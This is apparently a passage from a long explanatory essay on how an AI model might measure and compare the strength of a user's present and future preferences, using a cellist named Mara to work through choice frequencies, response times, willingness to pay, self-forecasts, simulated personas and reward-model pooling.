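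This is good evidence that people's stated sums reflect something they use when weighing one improvement against another. But counting wins was already right in five cases out of six, so the sums mattered only in a minority. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several versions of this experiment in a pilot and expanded the one that looked promising, so the result may look better than it would in a fresh test.

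The researchers then trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the full dataset, one on the sums labelers would pay and the other on which answer they preferred. On new pairs, the two versions picked the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the researchers weighted each pair by how much the labeler would pay, the version trained on sums scored 56.7% and the other 52.8%. The version trained on sums did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. This is roughly what one would expect if training on sums sacrifices small improvements for large ones.

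On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the model trained on sums won 5.9% of the time and the one trained on winners won 3.8%. The relative gain is about 55%, but the absolute gain is 2.1 percentage points, and the paper gives no margin of error.

Five people are too few to show how well a method would work for users in general. Only one labeler valued each pair in the training data, and on a small set that several people labeled, agreement was about 67%. The researchers paid roughly $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with other labelers, which rewards guessing what the others will say. Labelers didn't have to pay the amounts they named. Some of the labels weren't in money, because the researchers also tried setting one reference improvement to 1 and asking for all other values relative to it. To make values comparable across labelers, they divided each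 person's values by the spread of those values.

The experiments therefore support asking people for amounts, but they give little evidence on whether the same stated amount reflects an equally strong preference in two people, or in one person on two dates. The labelers were also valuing answers to other people's questions, whereas Mara would be valuing her own evenings.

### Stated sums and real payments

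Whitfill and Slocum defend their use of unpaid answers by citing *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005). Hypothetical bias is the amount by which what people say they would pay exceeds what they actually pay. Across 28 studies, Murphy and colleagues found that the median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35, with some ratios much higher.

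Later reviews give different figures. Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 77 studies of consumer goods and services and found that hypothetical answers were 21% too high on average. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which draws on 462 observations from 87 studies, reports that they were too high by a factor of two. Part of the difference is probably because Schmidt and Bijmolt left out public goods, such as nature conservation, which earlier reviews had focused on.

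If Mara always exaggerated by 21%, the assistant could still compare her answers, because the ratio between them would be correct. But the comparison becomes misleading if the exaggeration varies. Suppose a session tonight and a free evening next year are each worth $10 to her. If she actually buys the session but only imagines buying the free evening, the assistant will record $10 and $12.10, and her later preference will look stronger. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found a larger bias for more valuable products. They had predicted this because people's budgets limit what they can spend but not what they can say they would spend. Hypothetical sums may therefore exaggerate the gap between strong and weak preferences.

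Schmidt and Bijmolt found that inferring what people would pay from their choices among products that differ in price and other features added about 10 percentage points to the bias, compared with asking directly. Marketers are commonly advised to use the indirect method, but for Mara's assistant the direct question is simpler and, on this evidence, more accurate.

Burone and Leitner (2025) asked people whether they would pay a particular sum for better health, then asked how much they would pay. The sum in the first question had a sizeable effect on the answers to the second. So the assistant shouldn't begin with "Last year you said $10."

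### Buying prices and selling prices

The assistant could ask Mara what she would pay to get a practice session, or what she would accept to give one up. The two sums are equal in the quasi-linear formula, but people usually ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

*Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) measured buying and selling prices for lottery tickets, with real stakes, in surveys of 4,000 US adults. One ticket, for example, gave an even chance of winning 10,000 points (about $10) or nothing. On average, people would sell a ticket for 90% of its expected value but would pay only 68% of it to buy one. The average ratio of a person's selling price to their buying price was 2.07, but the median was only 1.18, so a minority with very large gaps pulled the average up. About 30% of people gave a higher buying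 price than selling price.

Suppose the assistant asks Mara tonight what she would pay for a practice session, and next year asks what she would accept to give up a free evening. If each is worth $10 to her and she answers like the average person in these surveys, she will say $6.80 and $9. Her later preference will look 32% stronger because the assistant asked what she would accept instead of what she would pay.

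Converting selling prices into buying prices with an average ratio would not solve this, because Chapman and colleagues found that knowing a person's selling price barely helped predict their buying price. Careless answers don't explain this, since people's buying prices for two different tickets were strongly related, and so were their selling prices. It therefore isn't clear which price, if either, measures how much a person values the ticket. The assistant can at least ask for a buying price on both dates.

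Even then, results are hard to compare over time. Chapman and colleagues surveyed 1,465 of the participants again about six months later, and people's results on the survey's measures correlated at only 0.33 to 0.44 with their earlier ones. A change in Mara's price over a year is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that her preference has changed.

A free evening has no obvious cash value, unlike a lottery ticket. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tuncel and Hammitt, 2014) found that the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up is larger for things that people don't normally buy and sell. The gap was smaller when people had experience valuing the item in a market, and when the procedure rewarded truthful answers. Mara may therefore give steadier prices for a practice room, which she has rented before, than for "an evening with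 nothing in it".

### When money changes in value

Richer people generally offer more for the same thing. In *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025) analyzed 396 studies of what people would pay for benefits from nature, such as clean water. They found an income elasticity of about 0.6, with a 95% range from 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.6, a 10% higher income goes with offers about 6% higher, and a doubled income with offers about 52% higher. This may be at least partly because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who has more of them, though people with different incomes can also want different things.

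Mara might also become richer. Suppose she prefers practice tonight as strongly as she prefers free evenings in a year, with a utility difference of 10 at each date. An extra dollar is worth 1 unit of utility to her tonight, but half a unit next year, when she has a better job.

| | Utility difference | Value of an extra dollar | What she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight, for practice | 10 | 1 | $10 |
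| In a year, for free evenings | 10 | 0.5 | $20 |

An assistant that compared the dollar amounts would conclude that she will want free evenings twice as much as she now wants practice, and it would decline the contract. But she would want the evenings exactly as much as she now wants practice, and the amounts would differ only because each dollar had become less valuable to her. If she lost her job instead, each dollar would matter more to her, so she would offer fewer of them and the assistant would give her later preference too little weight.

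If the elasticity of 0.6 applied to Mara, her income would have to rise to about 3.2 times its present level before her offers doubled. But that elasticity comes from comparing average offers and average incomes across studies of nature, so it may not describe how one person's offers change when her salary goes up. The value of a dollar to Mara can also change while her income stays the same, for instance if she has a child or starts saving for a house.

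Dollar amounts give the assistant good ratios within each date, but dollars are not a common unit across dates. To compare the dates, the assistant needs to know how λ has changed, and it can't learn that from any amount Mara states for A or B.

### Paying for the later self and paying as the later self

The assistant could ask Mara tonight, "How much would you pay now to have your evenings free next year, when you'll want them free?" Her answer wouldn't measure how strongly she will want those evenings free next year. It would save the assistant from waiting a year, and because it would be in tonight's dollars, the changing value of money wouldn't matter.

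Let A and B now stand for practice and free evenings next year. The sum she would pay tonight for B is

(u_now(B) − u_now(A)) / λ_now,

and the sum she would pay in a year is

(u_later(B) − u_later(A)) / λ_later.

The utilities in the top line are her present self's. They include whatever concern she has tonight for the person she will become, so her answer measures how much she now cares whether her later self gets what it wants. Suppose she says $3 now, though in a year she might pay $20. She may expect to want free evenings only mildly, she may expect to want them badly but feel little sympathy for someone who has given up the cello, or she may not quite believe that she will change.

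The amount a person would pay now to satisfy a later preference can be negative. Fernando, the man in Burri's example who wants to commit money to charity before he comes to prefer portraits, might pay a lot tonight to stop his later self from getting them. We couldn't infer from that how much his later self will want them. If the assistant used Mara's $3 as the strength of her later preference, it would be relying on her present self to measure both her present and later preferences.

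Nobody can yet ask the later Mara what she would pay. The assistant could have a language model answer for her, based on a description of what she expects to want. Ford and colleagues tested six language models in a similar role. They gave each model a description of a person's preferences, then asked what that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and what price change would make the person indifferent between two of them. The answers showed large inconsistencies on the two checks on adding and subtracting sums, even after averaging over repeated questions. The largest were between prices for single items and prices for swapping one item for another. An assistant that relied on such answers could make Mara's later preference look stronger or weaker than her present one just by changing the form of the question.

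## Gathering evidence about preferences the user does not yet have

Choice frequencies, response times and prices all come from the person whose preferences they measure. Mara's future self hasn't provided any of this evidence yet, and the music school wants an answer tonight. The assistant could ask Mara to predict what she will want, ask people who have already lost interest in an instrument, track how Mara's preferences have changed so far, or have a language model simulate her.

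### Mara's own forecast

A forecast measures what Mara believes tonight about her later preferences. The best-known error in such beliefs is projection bias, in which people exaggerate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. *A Perspective on Consumers 3.0* describes evidence from real purchases. Shoppers who ordered cold-weather items from a catalogue were 3.95% more likely to return them if the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower. People also bought more convertibles on unusually warm, clear days.

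De-Magistris and Gracia (2016), in *Assessing Projection Bias in Consumers' Food Preferences*, measured projection bias in money by auctioning cheese to hungry and satiated people for later delivery. Hungry people offered a higher premium than satiated people, even for cheese that would arrive when they were full.

Economists often model the bias as a mixture of the two selves' preferences:

forecast difference = (1 − α) × later difference + α × present difference.

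Here α is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 1 for someone who assumes that she will never change. In the earlier example, Mara's present self preferred practice by 6 and her later self preferred free evenings by 8. If α is one half, she will predict a preference for free evenings of only 1, which is the right direction but an eighth of the true strength. An assistant that relied on this prediction and gave both selves equal weight would sign the contract, because 6 is more than 1. It should have declined, because her later preference is actually 8.

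To look for this error, the assistant could ask about the same future week on several days. If Mara's forecast for next year rises after a good lesson and falls after a bad one, her mood that day is probably affecting it. *"These pretzels are making me thirsty" so I'll have water tomorrow* suggests that such patterns can be reasonable, since someone who is thirsty today may reasonably expect to be in a similar situation tomorrow. That explanation is less convincing when a single cello lesson changes a forecast about an evening a year away. A steady forecast doesn't prove that she is unbiased, though, because a lasting love of the cello would distort every forecast by the same amount.

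Hunger and weather change within hours or days, so we can't infer from these studies what α is for a change that takes a year. Mara also already expects her preference to reverse, unlike people who simply project their tastes forward. *Zero party data between hype and hope* describes an experiment by Kahneman and Snell in which people ate a bowl of yogurt while listening to the same piece of music on seven consecutive days. Their predictions of how much they would like the yogurt and the music were systematically biased, even over a single week.

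### Why timing a forecast does not help

Suppose the assistant asks Mara tonight, "A year from now, would you rather practise or have a free evening?" and times her answer. In the model that Echenique and colleagues use, drift is the utility difference for the person answering. But Mara is choosing between two predictions, not between two ways to spend an evening, so a fast answer shows only that she finds one prediction clearly more likely.

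When a user predicts a future preference, her response time can depend on how certain she is of the prediction. If she is certain that she will be mildly relieved to have her evenings free, she will answer quickly. If she thinks she will either give up the cello entirely or join an orchestra, but doesn't know which, she will answer slowly, although she expects to care a great deal in both cases. An assistant that treated faster answers as stronger preferences would rate the mild preference as the stronger one.

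Repeating the question has the same problem. If she predicts "free evening" nine times out of ten, the log-odds of 2.2 measure her confidence in the prediction. The assistant would also have to subtract the time she spends imagining the future, along with her reading time, from her response times. The response times are still useful for identifying the forecasts she is unsure about and should revisit.

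### Experiences that a person cannot value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some forecasts fail even without bias, because people can't learn from any description what certain experiences, such as becoming a parent, will be like for them. Before having a child, a person therefore can't assign a value to being a parent, so she can't compare its expected utility with that of staying childless. The experience may also change what she cares about, so knowing her present values well would not be enough to make the forecast.

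One reply is that not knowing a value is ordinary uncertainty. Suppose Mara gives a 70% chance to preferring free evenings by 8 and a 30% chance to still preferring practice by 6. Her expected later preference is 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 6, or 3.8 in favor of free evenings. Paul can answer that Mara needs a source for these probabilities and values. If she takes them from other people's reports, she is making one of the most personal decisions of her life without relying on her own view of what it would be like.

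Another reply is that the decision may not require a precise value. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes someone who values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. He gives the present self three quarters of the weight and the later self one quarter, so parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for remaining child-free. Parenthood would still score higher if the later value were above 24, so someone who knew only that most parents come to value their new life enormously could reach the same decision.

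Paul's argument also has less force for Mara than for a prospective parent, because she had free evenings before she took up the cello and knows what they are like. But she can't easily imagine no longer caring about the music, and how much she cares will affect how badly she wants the time back.

### People who have already changed

The assistant could ask people who once practised every evening and later stopped. It could offer them real choices and record how often they choose a free evening, how quickly they choose, and what they would pay for one. This would measure actual preferences after the change, but those of other people rather than the user.

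The assistant needs to ask how much they value their evenings, as well as whether they are glad they stopped, because being glad shows only which option they prefer. Pettigrew gives an example of someone who slightly prefers parenthood to a child-free life, at 128 to 120, and who would still prefer it after adopting, but at 12 to 8. He would sincerely say he was glad he had adopted, even though he now valued his life far less. With the same weights as before, parenthood scores 99 and the child-free life scores 120.

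The choice of group matters too. Former players who now love their free evenings can show how strong Mara's preference will be if she changes as they did, but not how likely she is to change, because the group leaves out everyone who kept playing. An assistant that used their average as her expected preference would ignore the 30% chance in the example above and get 8 instead of 3.8.

Even within the right group, people may differ widely. The assistant can check this by predicting each former player's answers from the others' answers. If those predictions are poor, its prediction for Mara will probably be poor too.

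### Measuring the same user again

Repeated measurement replaces predictions with observations, but only as time passes. If Mara could postpone the contract for six months, the assistant could ask her every month and see whether her preference for practice was weakening. It would still have to extend the trend to later dates, but each new answer would test the previous month's projection.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) measured how often everyday preferences shift by surveying 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants named something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again afterwards. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Most events therefore produced no such shift, even though participants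 had picked the preferences most likely to change. Some of the shifts may also reflect careless ratings. Participants also predicted their later ratings, so researchers can use the released dataset to test self-forecasts directly.

People can change their answers without changing their preferences. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had eight people rate chatbot conversations and rate 71 of them again about 44 hours later. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 and fell in 32 of those. Of the five qualities tested, only trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence after five tests on eight people. The interviews are more helpful. Some participants had tried the advice or checked it against other sources, so they had learned something about the answer but still wanted the same things. Similarly, if Mara loses interest in the practice room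 because its heating is broken, she may still want to practise.

### Considered change and noise

*Moral Change or Noise?* examines this problem with choices about who should receive a kidney. Each question described two hypothetical patients by eight features, such as years of life gained and number of dependent children, and participants chose which one should get the only available kidney. They answered 60 questions per session, with up to five sessions spread over up to two weeks. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them.

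The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were less consistent when a question involved more trade-offs, and when their other answers implied that they valued the two options about equally. People who took longer on a question also tended to be less consistent, which is what we would expect if response times reflect difficulty.

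To look for changes in how people decided, the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions. Agreement between the models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). The researchers then split participants at the median on two measures, the consistency of their repeated answers and the stability of their models.

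| Answers | Models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features over time |
| Consistent | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then relied on fewer |
| Inconsistent | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features |
| Inconsistent | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their importance |

These groups describe how people's answers changed, but not why. People who relied on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers. Or they may have grown tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that choices alone can't distinguish the two, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. The measure of model stability also picks up some noise, since each model had to learn the importance of eight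 features from only 60 answers.

Instability made people harder to predict. Neural networks that used the Bradley–Terry model and learned from one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the last group in the table than for the first. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an inconsistent answer. For the last group, models trained on one session also made more errors as time passed, which is better evidence of real change because constant noise would not make the error rate rise. The increase was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions.

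Mara's assistant could borrow the design by asking some questions twice on the same evening. Suppose she picks practice 88% of the time tonight and 27% of the time in a year. Two answers from tonight will differ 21% of the time, two from the same evening next year 39%, and one from each date 67%. If answers a year apart differed no more often than answers from one evening, the assistant would have little evidence of change. The comparison still wouldn't show whether she had thought about it. The assistant would also have to disguise the repeated questions.

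### Simulating the later self

A language model could predict Mara's later answers from a description of her, her past choices and whatever she says about the coming year. Such a simulation of a particular person is usually called a digital twin or persona. Its answers reflect what the model infers about people like her, so researchers test them against real people's answers.

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas of Dutch survey participants from information collected before 2023 and used them to predict the same people's later answers. On the survey's regular questions, the best personas matched about 53% of answers exactly, compared with 48% for a model with no information about the person. The personas reproduced the overall spread of answers less well in areas such as leisure and personality than in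 those such as religion and family, which is discouraging for a question about free evenings.

Much of a twin's apparent accuracy can come from general patterns in what people say. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that twins could reproduce average results while providing little information about which individuals differed from the average. A simulation of Mara's later self might therefore resemble a typical former cellist. More personal detail does help. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) found that simulations built from people's own detailed accounts were closer to those people on nearly every measure than simulations built from demographic facts.

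Predicting a change is harder than predicting a stable answer. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested twins on surveys that people had answered repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Changing the date or the events in the instructions made little difference to accuracy, which stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% for one model, even though the models usually recognized the date they had been given. Putting next year's date in a twin's instructions may therefore do little to make its answers resemble the ones Mara will give next year.

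Models can also miss changes that have already happened. Li and colleagues tested 25 models on long simulated conversations in which a user mentioned a life event but didn't restate the preference it had changed. When the models were wrong, all 25 chose the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly, after the researchers removed questions that were easy to answer without the history. Newer models may do better. For two of the most recent models tested, adding a sentence stating the new preference raised accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. So Mara should tell her assistant directly what she expects to want.

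Simulations can show change that has no cause, and they can also miss real change. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), people who answered the same questions ten days apart switched sides 8.1% of the time. Standard simulations built on one language model switched 14.9% to 18.1% of the time when asked twice, though nothing had changed between the two askings. With another model, most types of simulation switched less often than people did, in one case only 0.4% of the time. The assistant should therefore ask its simulated Mara the same question several times with the same date before treating a difference between dates as meaningful. Consistent answers would show only that the simulation was stable, since they could all be wrong.

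### Pooling answers from several dates

Suppose the assistant collects the same number of choices on each of three dates, then trains one reward model on all of them without recording the dates.

| Date | Share choosing practice | Log-odds of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 99% | +4.60 |
| In six months | 25% | −1.10 |
| In a year | 20% | −1.39 |
| Average of the three log-odds | | +0.70 |
| All choices pooled | 48% | −0.08 |

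If the noise scale is the same throughout, the average utility difference favors practice. The reward model learns the log-odds of the pooled share, which slightly favors free evenings. The two results differ because shares level off near 100%, so pooling loses most of the strength of tonight's preference.

The average gives the three dates equal weight, which may not be right. It favors practice only if tonight's true share is above 92.3%.

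Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a general version of this result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input "hidden context", and the date of a comparison is one of their examples. They showed that with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on enough comparisons of every pair ranks options by their Borda count, which here means an option's average probability of beating another option. With only two options, the Borda count is the pooled share.

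*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the link between Borda counts and Bradley–Terry scores to Ernst Zermelo, whose work predates Bradley and Terry's. Earlier proofs of this link assumed that a single Bradley–Terry model had generated all the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that Bradley–Terry scores still rank options by Borda count when that assumption is false.

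They also proved that the ranking matches average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option. Mara's change of heart doesn't meet that condition, because it raises the value of free evenings and lowers the value of practice. In general, no method that uses only the winner of each comparison can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited data. They partly address this by having the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each option. On a dataset that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, one such model attributed 53% of the variation in utility to the text it was given, compared with 89% and 77% when it was trained on each kind of judgement separately. Developers can tell from such a drop that something is missing, but not what it is.

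*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that a type of model can fit every individual and still fail to fit the population. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the resulting loss as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that training achieves. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives the exact condition for comparison data to fit a single Bradley–Terry model. This condition implies that the odds of A over B must equal the odds of A over C times the odds of C over B.

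This lets the assistant detect when it has mixed data for different dates. Suppose that tonight Mara prefers practice to a split week, and a split week to free evenings, by 2 each in log-odds. In a year, both preferences reverse, each with a strength of 1. In the pooled data, she picks practice over a split week, and a split week over free evenings, 57% of the time, or odds of 1.35. The odds of her picking practice over free evenings should then be about 1.8, but they are only 1.2. She appears to prefer practice to free evenings less consistently than to a split week, which also breaks Davidson and Marschak's condition.

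Repeated questions can recover the average without modeling what the hidden context is, as Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show. The assistant only has to know which answers belong together. If practice wins W of n choices in one session, one of their methods estimates its log-odds as

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − W)),

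where a bracket is zero if it has no terms. Ten wins out of ten give 2.93, where the usual formula would give infinity. Averaged over the three dates in the table, the expected estimate is −0.04 with one question per date, +0.02 with six and +0.13 with ten. It approaches the true value of +0.70 as the number of questions grows. Ten answers are still noisy, so a single user's estimate could easily have the wrong sign. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility, but they assume that the system can average over many sessions.

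Developers who expect preferences to drift sometimes give old data less weight instead. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method that reduces the weight exponentially with age, and reports that its error stays bounded in settings where standard training gets worse. If each of Mara's dates counts twice as much as the one before, the weighted share for practice falls to 33% and the weighted average of the log-odds is −0.45, so both measures now favor free evenings. This weighting is sensible if tonight's preference was a mistake or no longer matters. But the contract covers the evenings of both selves, and the rate at which old data lose weight would determine how much each self counts.

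## Putting present and later strengths on one scale

However the assistant gathers its evidence about next year, it ends up with two sets of numbers for Mara, one in today's unit and one in next year's. To weigh them against each other, it needs a conversion rate between the two units. Comparing the numbers directly assumes a rate of one to one, which is right only if something else about Mara has stayed the same.

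| Measure | What it estimates | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Choice frequencies | Utility difference divided by the noise scale | The noise scale |
| Ratio of mean choice to mean decision time | Drift divided by the barrier | The barrier |
| Choices and times combined | Drift divided by the noise in the evidence | The noise in the evidence |
| Willingness to pay | Utility difference divided by the value of a dollar | The value of a dollar |

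### How caution and noise change the comparison

Suppose that tonight Mara's drift towards practice is 1.0 and her barrier is 1. In a year her drift towards free evenings will be 0.6, but she will have become more careful, so her barrier will be 2. The formulas in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* then give these values:

| | Tonight, for practice | In a year, for free evenings |
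|---|---|---|
| How often she picks it | 88% | 92% |
| Mean decision time | 0.76 seconds | 2.78 seconds |
| Log-odds (2am) | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Mean choice ÷ mean time (m/a) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Product of the last two rows (2m²) | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| Drift recovered from the product | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Suppose an assistant gives her present and later selves equal weight. If it used only her choices, it would compare 2.0 with 2.4, conclude that her later preference is stronger, and decline the contract. If it used the ratio of choices to times, it would compare 1.0 with 0.3, conclude that her present preference is more than three times as strong, and sign the contract.

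Mara's caution causes both errors. As before, multiplying the two estimates cancels the barrier, and the square root of half the product gives the drifts, 1.0 and 0.6. The assistant still needs accurate decision times. If it left half a second of reading time in each one, it would get 0.78 and 0.55, and the two preferences would look closer in strength than they are.

The calculation also relies on a convention. The formulas set the size of the noise in the evidence to 1, whoever is choosing and whenever they choose. Let σ be its actual size, meaning the standard deviation of the noise that builds up in one second of comparing, and let μ and b be the drift and barrier before any rescaling. Then

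log-odds = 2bμ/σ²

mean choice / mean decision time = μ/b,

and combining them recovers μ/σ. If σ is 1 at both dates, Mara's present preference is stronger, by 1.0 to 0.6. But if her later self's noise has twice the standard deviation, the 0.6 stands for a raw difference of 1.2, and her later preference is stronger.

Her choices and times would be identical in both cases. With σ = 2, the raw barrier is 4, so the log-odds are still 2 × 4 × 1.2 / 4 = 2.4, and the ratio is still 1.2/4 = 0.3. The order reverses if her later noise is more than about 1.67 times her present noise. This result follows from the model's formulas, not from an experiment. If the model is right, the assistant could never tell which case it was in by collecting more timed choices between practice and free evenings.

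Payments have the same weakness, as the example of Mara's better-paid job showed, and using a unit other than dollars doesn't remove it. Suppose the new job also leaves her short of time, so an hour of chores lowers her utility by 5 units tonight and by 10 next year. The difference in utility between practice and a free evening is 10 units at both dates. She would do two hours of chores to get her practice tonight, but only one to get a free evening next year. Her later preference looks twice as strong as her present one when measured in dollars, but half as strong in hours of chores.

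Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove that when economists add up what different people would pay, the option that comes out ahead can depend on which good serves as money. Economists have ways to estimate how the value of a dollar differs between people, but Hammitt (2026) argues that each requires strong assumptions, and that anyone who weights people's dollars differently therefore has to rely on judgement.

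### Equal noise and just-noticeable differences

One solution is to treat equal noise as equal strength by definition. A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change a person can detect with a set probability, typically 75%. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed it as a common unit for everyone's pleasure: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz made a similar proposal for voting in 1952, based on how many levels of preference each voter can tell apart. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived Edgeworth's rule from more basic principles in 1975, and *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) derives it from different principles.

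If one just-noticeable difference is the gap that gives a 75% choice share, it equals log-odds of 1.1 in the Bradley–Terry model. Mara's present preference is therefore 1.8 just-noticeable differences (2.0/1.1) and her later one is 2.2 (2.4/1.1). On this definition, her later preference is stronger, and the assistant was right to compare log-odds directly.

Argenziano and Gilboa start from an observation by Luce. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but people do care how much sugar they get. In Luce's model, a person prefers x to y only if

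u(x) − u(y) > δ,

where δ is her just-noticeable difference. Doubling every utility also doubles δ, so the number of δ-sized steps between two options doesn't depend on the scale. Argenziano and Gilboa then add one principle, which they call Consistency. If a change affects only one person, society should prefer it exactly when that person does, and should ignore it if she can't tell the difference. The smallest change that counts for society is then one just-noticeable difference for whoever it affects. So each person's steps must count equally, and society should maximize

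u₁/δ₁ + u₂/δ₂ + … + uₙ/δₙ.

(Strictly, they prove this for outcomes that are whole numbers of steps apart.)

The rule fits some common moral judgements. A disabled driver is likely to notice every extra 100 meters between the parking space and the door, while other drivers may not, so the rule gives the disabled driver the closer space. It can also account for the changing value of money. Suppose Mara can just notice a price difference of $5 tonight and one of $10 next year. The $10 she would pay for practice and the $20 she would pay for free evenings are then worth two steps each, so the rule correctly treats the two preferences as equally strong. Ng warns that market data are usually too coarse for such comparisons and that researchers may need experiments.

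Ng also points out that Consistency is compelling only if people care about nothing but their own share. If one person's gain bothers another, society has a reason to look beyond the person who gains. Mara's selves don't meet this condition, because the present self has strong views about how the later self's evenings should go. Ng fixes this by holding everyone else's utility fixed instead of their share of goods. The proof still works, but choices alone are no longer enough evidence, because someone has to establish that the other utilities stayed the same.

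Mara's choices also contain more than one kind of noise, and the assistant's decision depends on which kind it equates. In the drift-diffusion model, she picks the better option 75% of the time when the drift is 0.55 divided by the barrier. Her just-noticeable difference therefore falls from 0.55 tonight to 0.27 next year only because she will take longer over her answers. If the assistant uses this difference as its unit, her later preference comes out stronger. If it equates the noise in the evidence instead, the strengths are 1.0 tonight and 0.6 next year, so her present preference comes out stronger. The second method seems better, because taking longer over a question doesn't mean she cares more about the answer.

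Distraction affects both versions. If it doubles Mara's noise next year, the rule halves the measured strength of her later preferences, although she may want her evenings as much as ever. To check for this, the assistant could ask her at both dates which of two lines is longer. The lines don't change, so a drop in accuracy at the same speed would suggest that she had become noisier in general. The assistant would still have to assume that her noise in judging lines rises and falls with her noise in judging evenings.

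Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that the rule can seem outrageous when people differ in how refined their tastes are. If a wine expert notices many steps between a fine wine and an ordinary one, and another person notices hardly any, the rule gives the expert the fine wine. But the other person might have learned to appreciate it if she had ever been able to afford it. They propose counting steps over several periods, which can justify giving the beginner good wine now because she will notice more later. In Mara's case, this would give the assistant a reason to make her fussier, since a self that notices more differences adds more to the total.

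Edgeworth accepted unequal results of this kind. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) reports that in an 1877 work he treated equal shares as only one possible outcome of maximizing total pleasure.

Small changes can also escape the rule if the assistant counts them one at a time. Ng's 1975 proof assumes that a change is an improvement if at least half of the people prefer it and nobody prefers things as they were. Argenziano and Gilboa object that this assumption permits taking a cent from someone who won't notice and giving it to someone who will, which feels like deception. Ng replies that the same transfer is also an improvement under their own formula. Mara's assistant could similarly move one more minute of each evening from free time to practice every week. Her later self might never notice any one change, but after a year she would have lost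 52 minutes of free time every evening. To prevent this, the assistant would have to count steps from the original schedule.

### Equal range or spread

Another approach, the zero-one rule, gives each self's worst option a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. This requires no assumption about noise, barriers or money. But if practice and free evenings are the only options, each self prefers its favorite by exactly 1, which removes the information about strength that the assistant set out to collect. Equal weights then always produce a tie.

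With more options, the result depends on which ones the assistant includes. Suppose Mara's present self has utilities of 10 for practice and 4 for free evenings, and her later self has 2 and 10, with each self measured on its own scale.

| Option added | Present self's utility for it | Later self's utility for it | Present strength after scaling | Later strength after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
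| Working late every evening | −2 | 0 | 6/12 = 0.50 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| A year off work | 12 | 30 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 8/28 = 0.29 |

With equal weights, the assistant should decline the contract if it adds the first option and sign if it adds the second, even though neither option is available. Pettigrew makes the same point with Michael, who keeps imagining worse horrors. Each new one raises the utility of everything else, including lemon ice cream, but imagining something terrible doesn't make anyone better off. *What Will Be Best for Me?* (Baumann 2018) compares the rule to saying that one athlete is better than another because she came second in the high jump and the other came third in a marathon.

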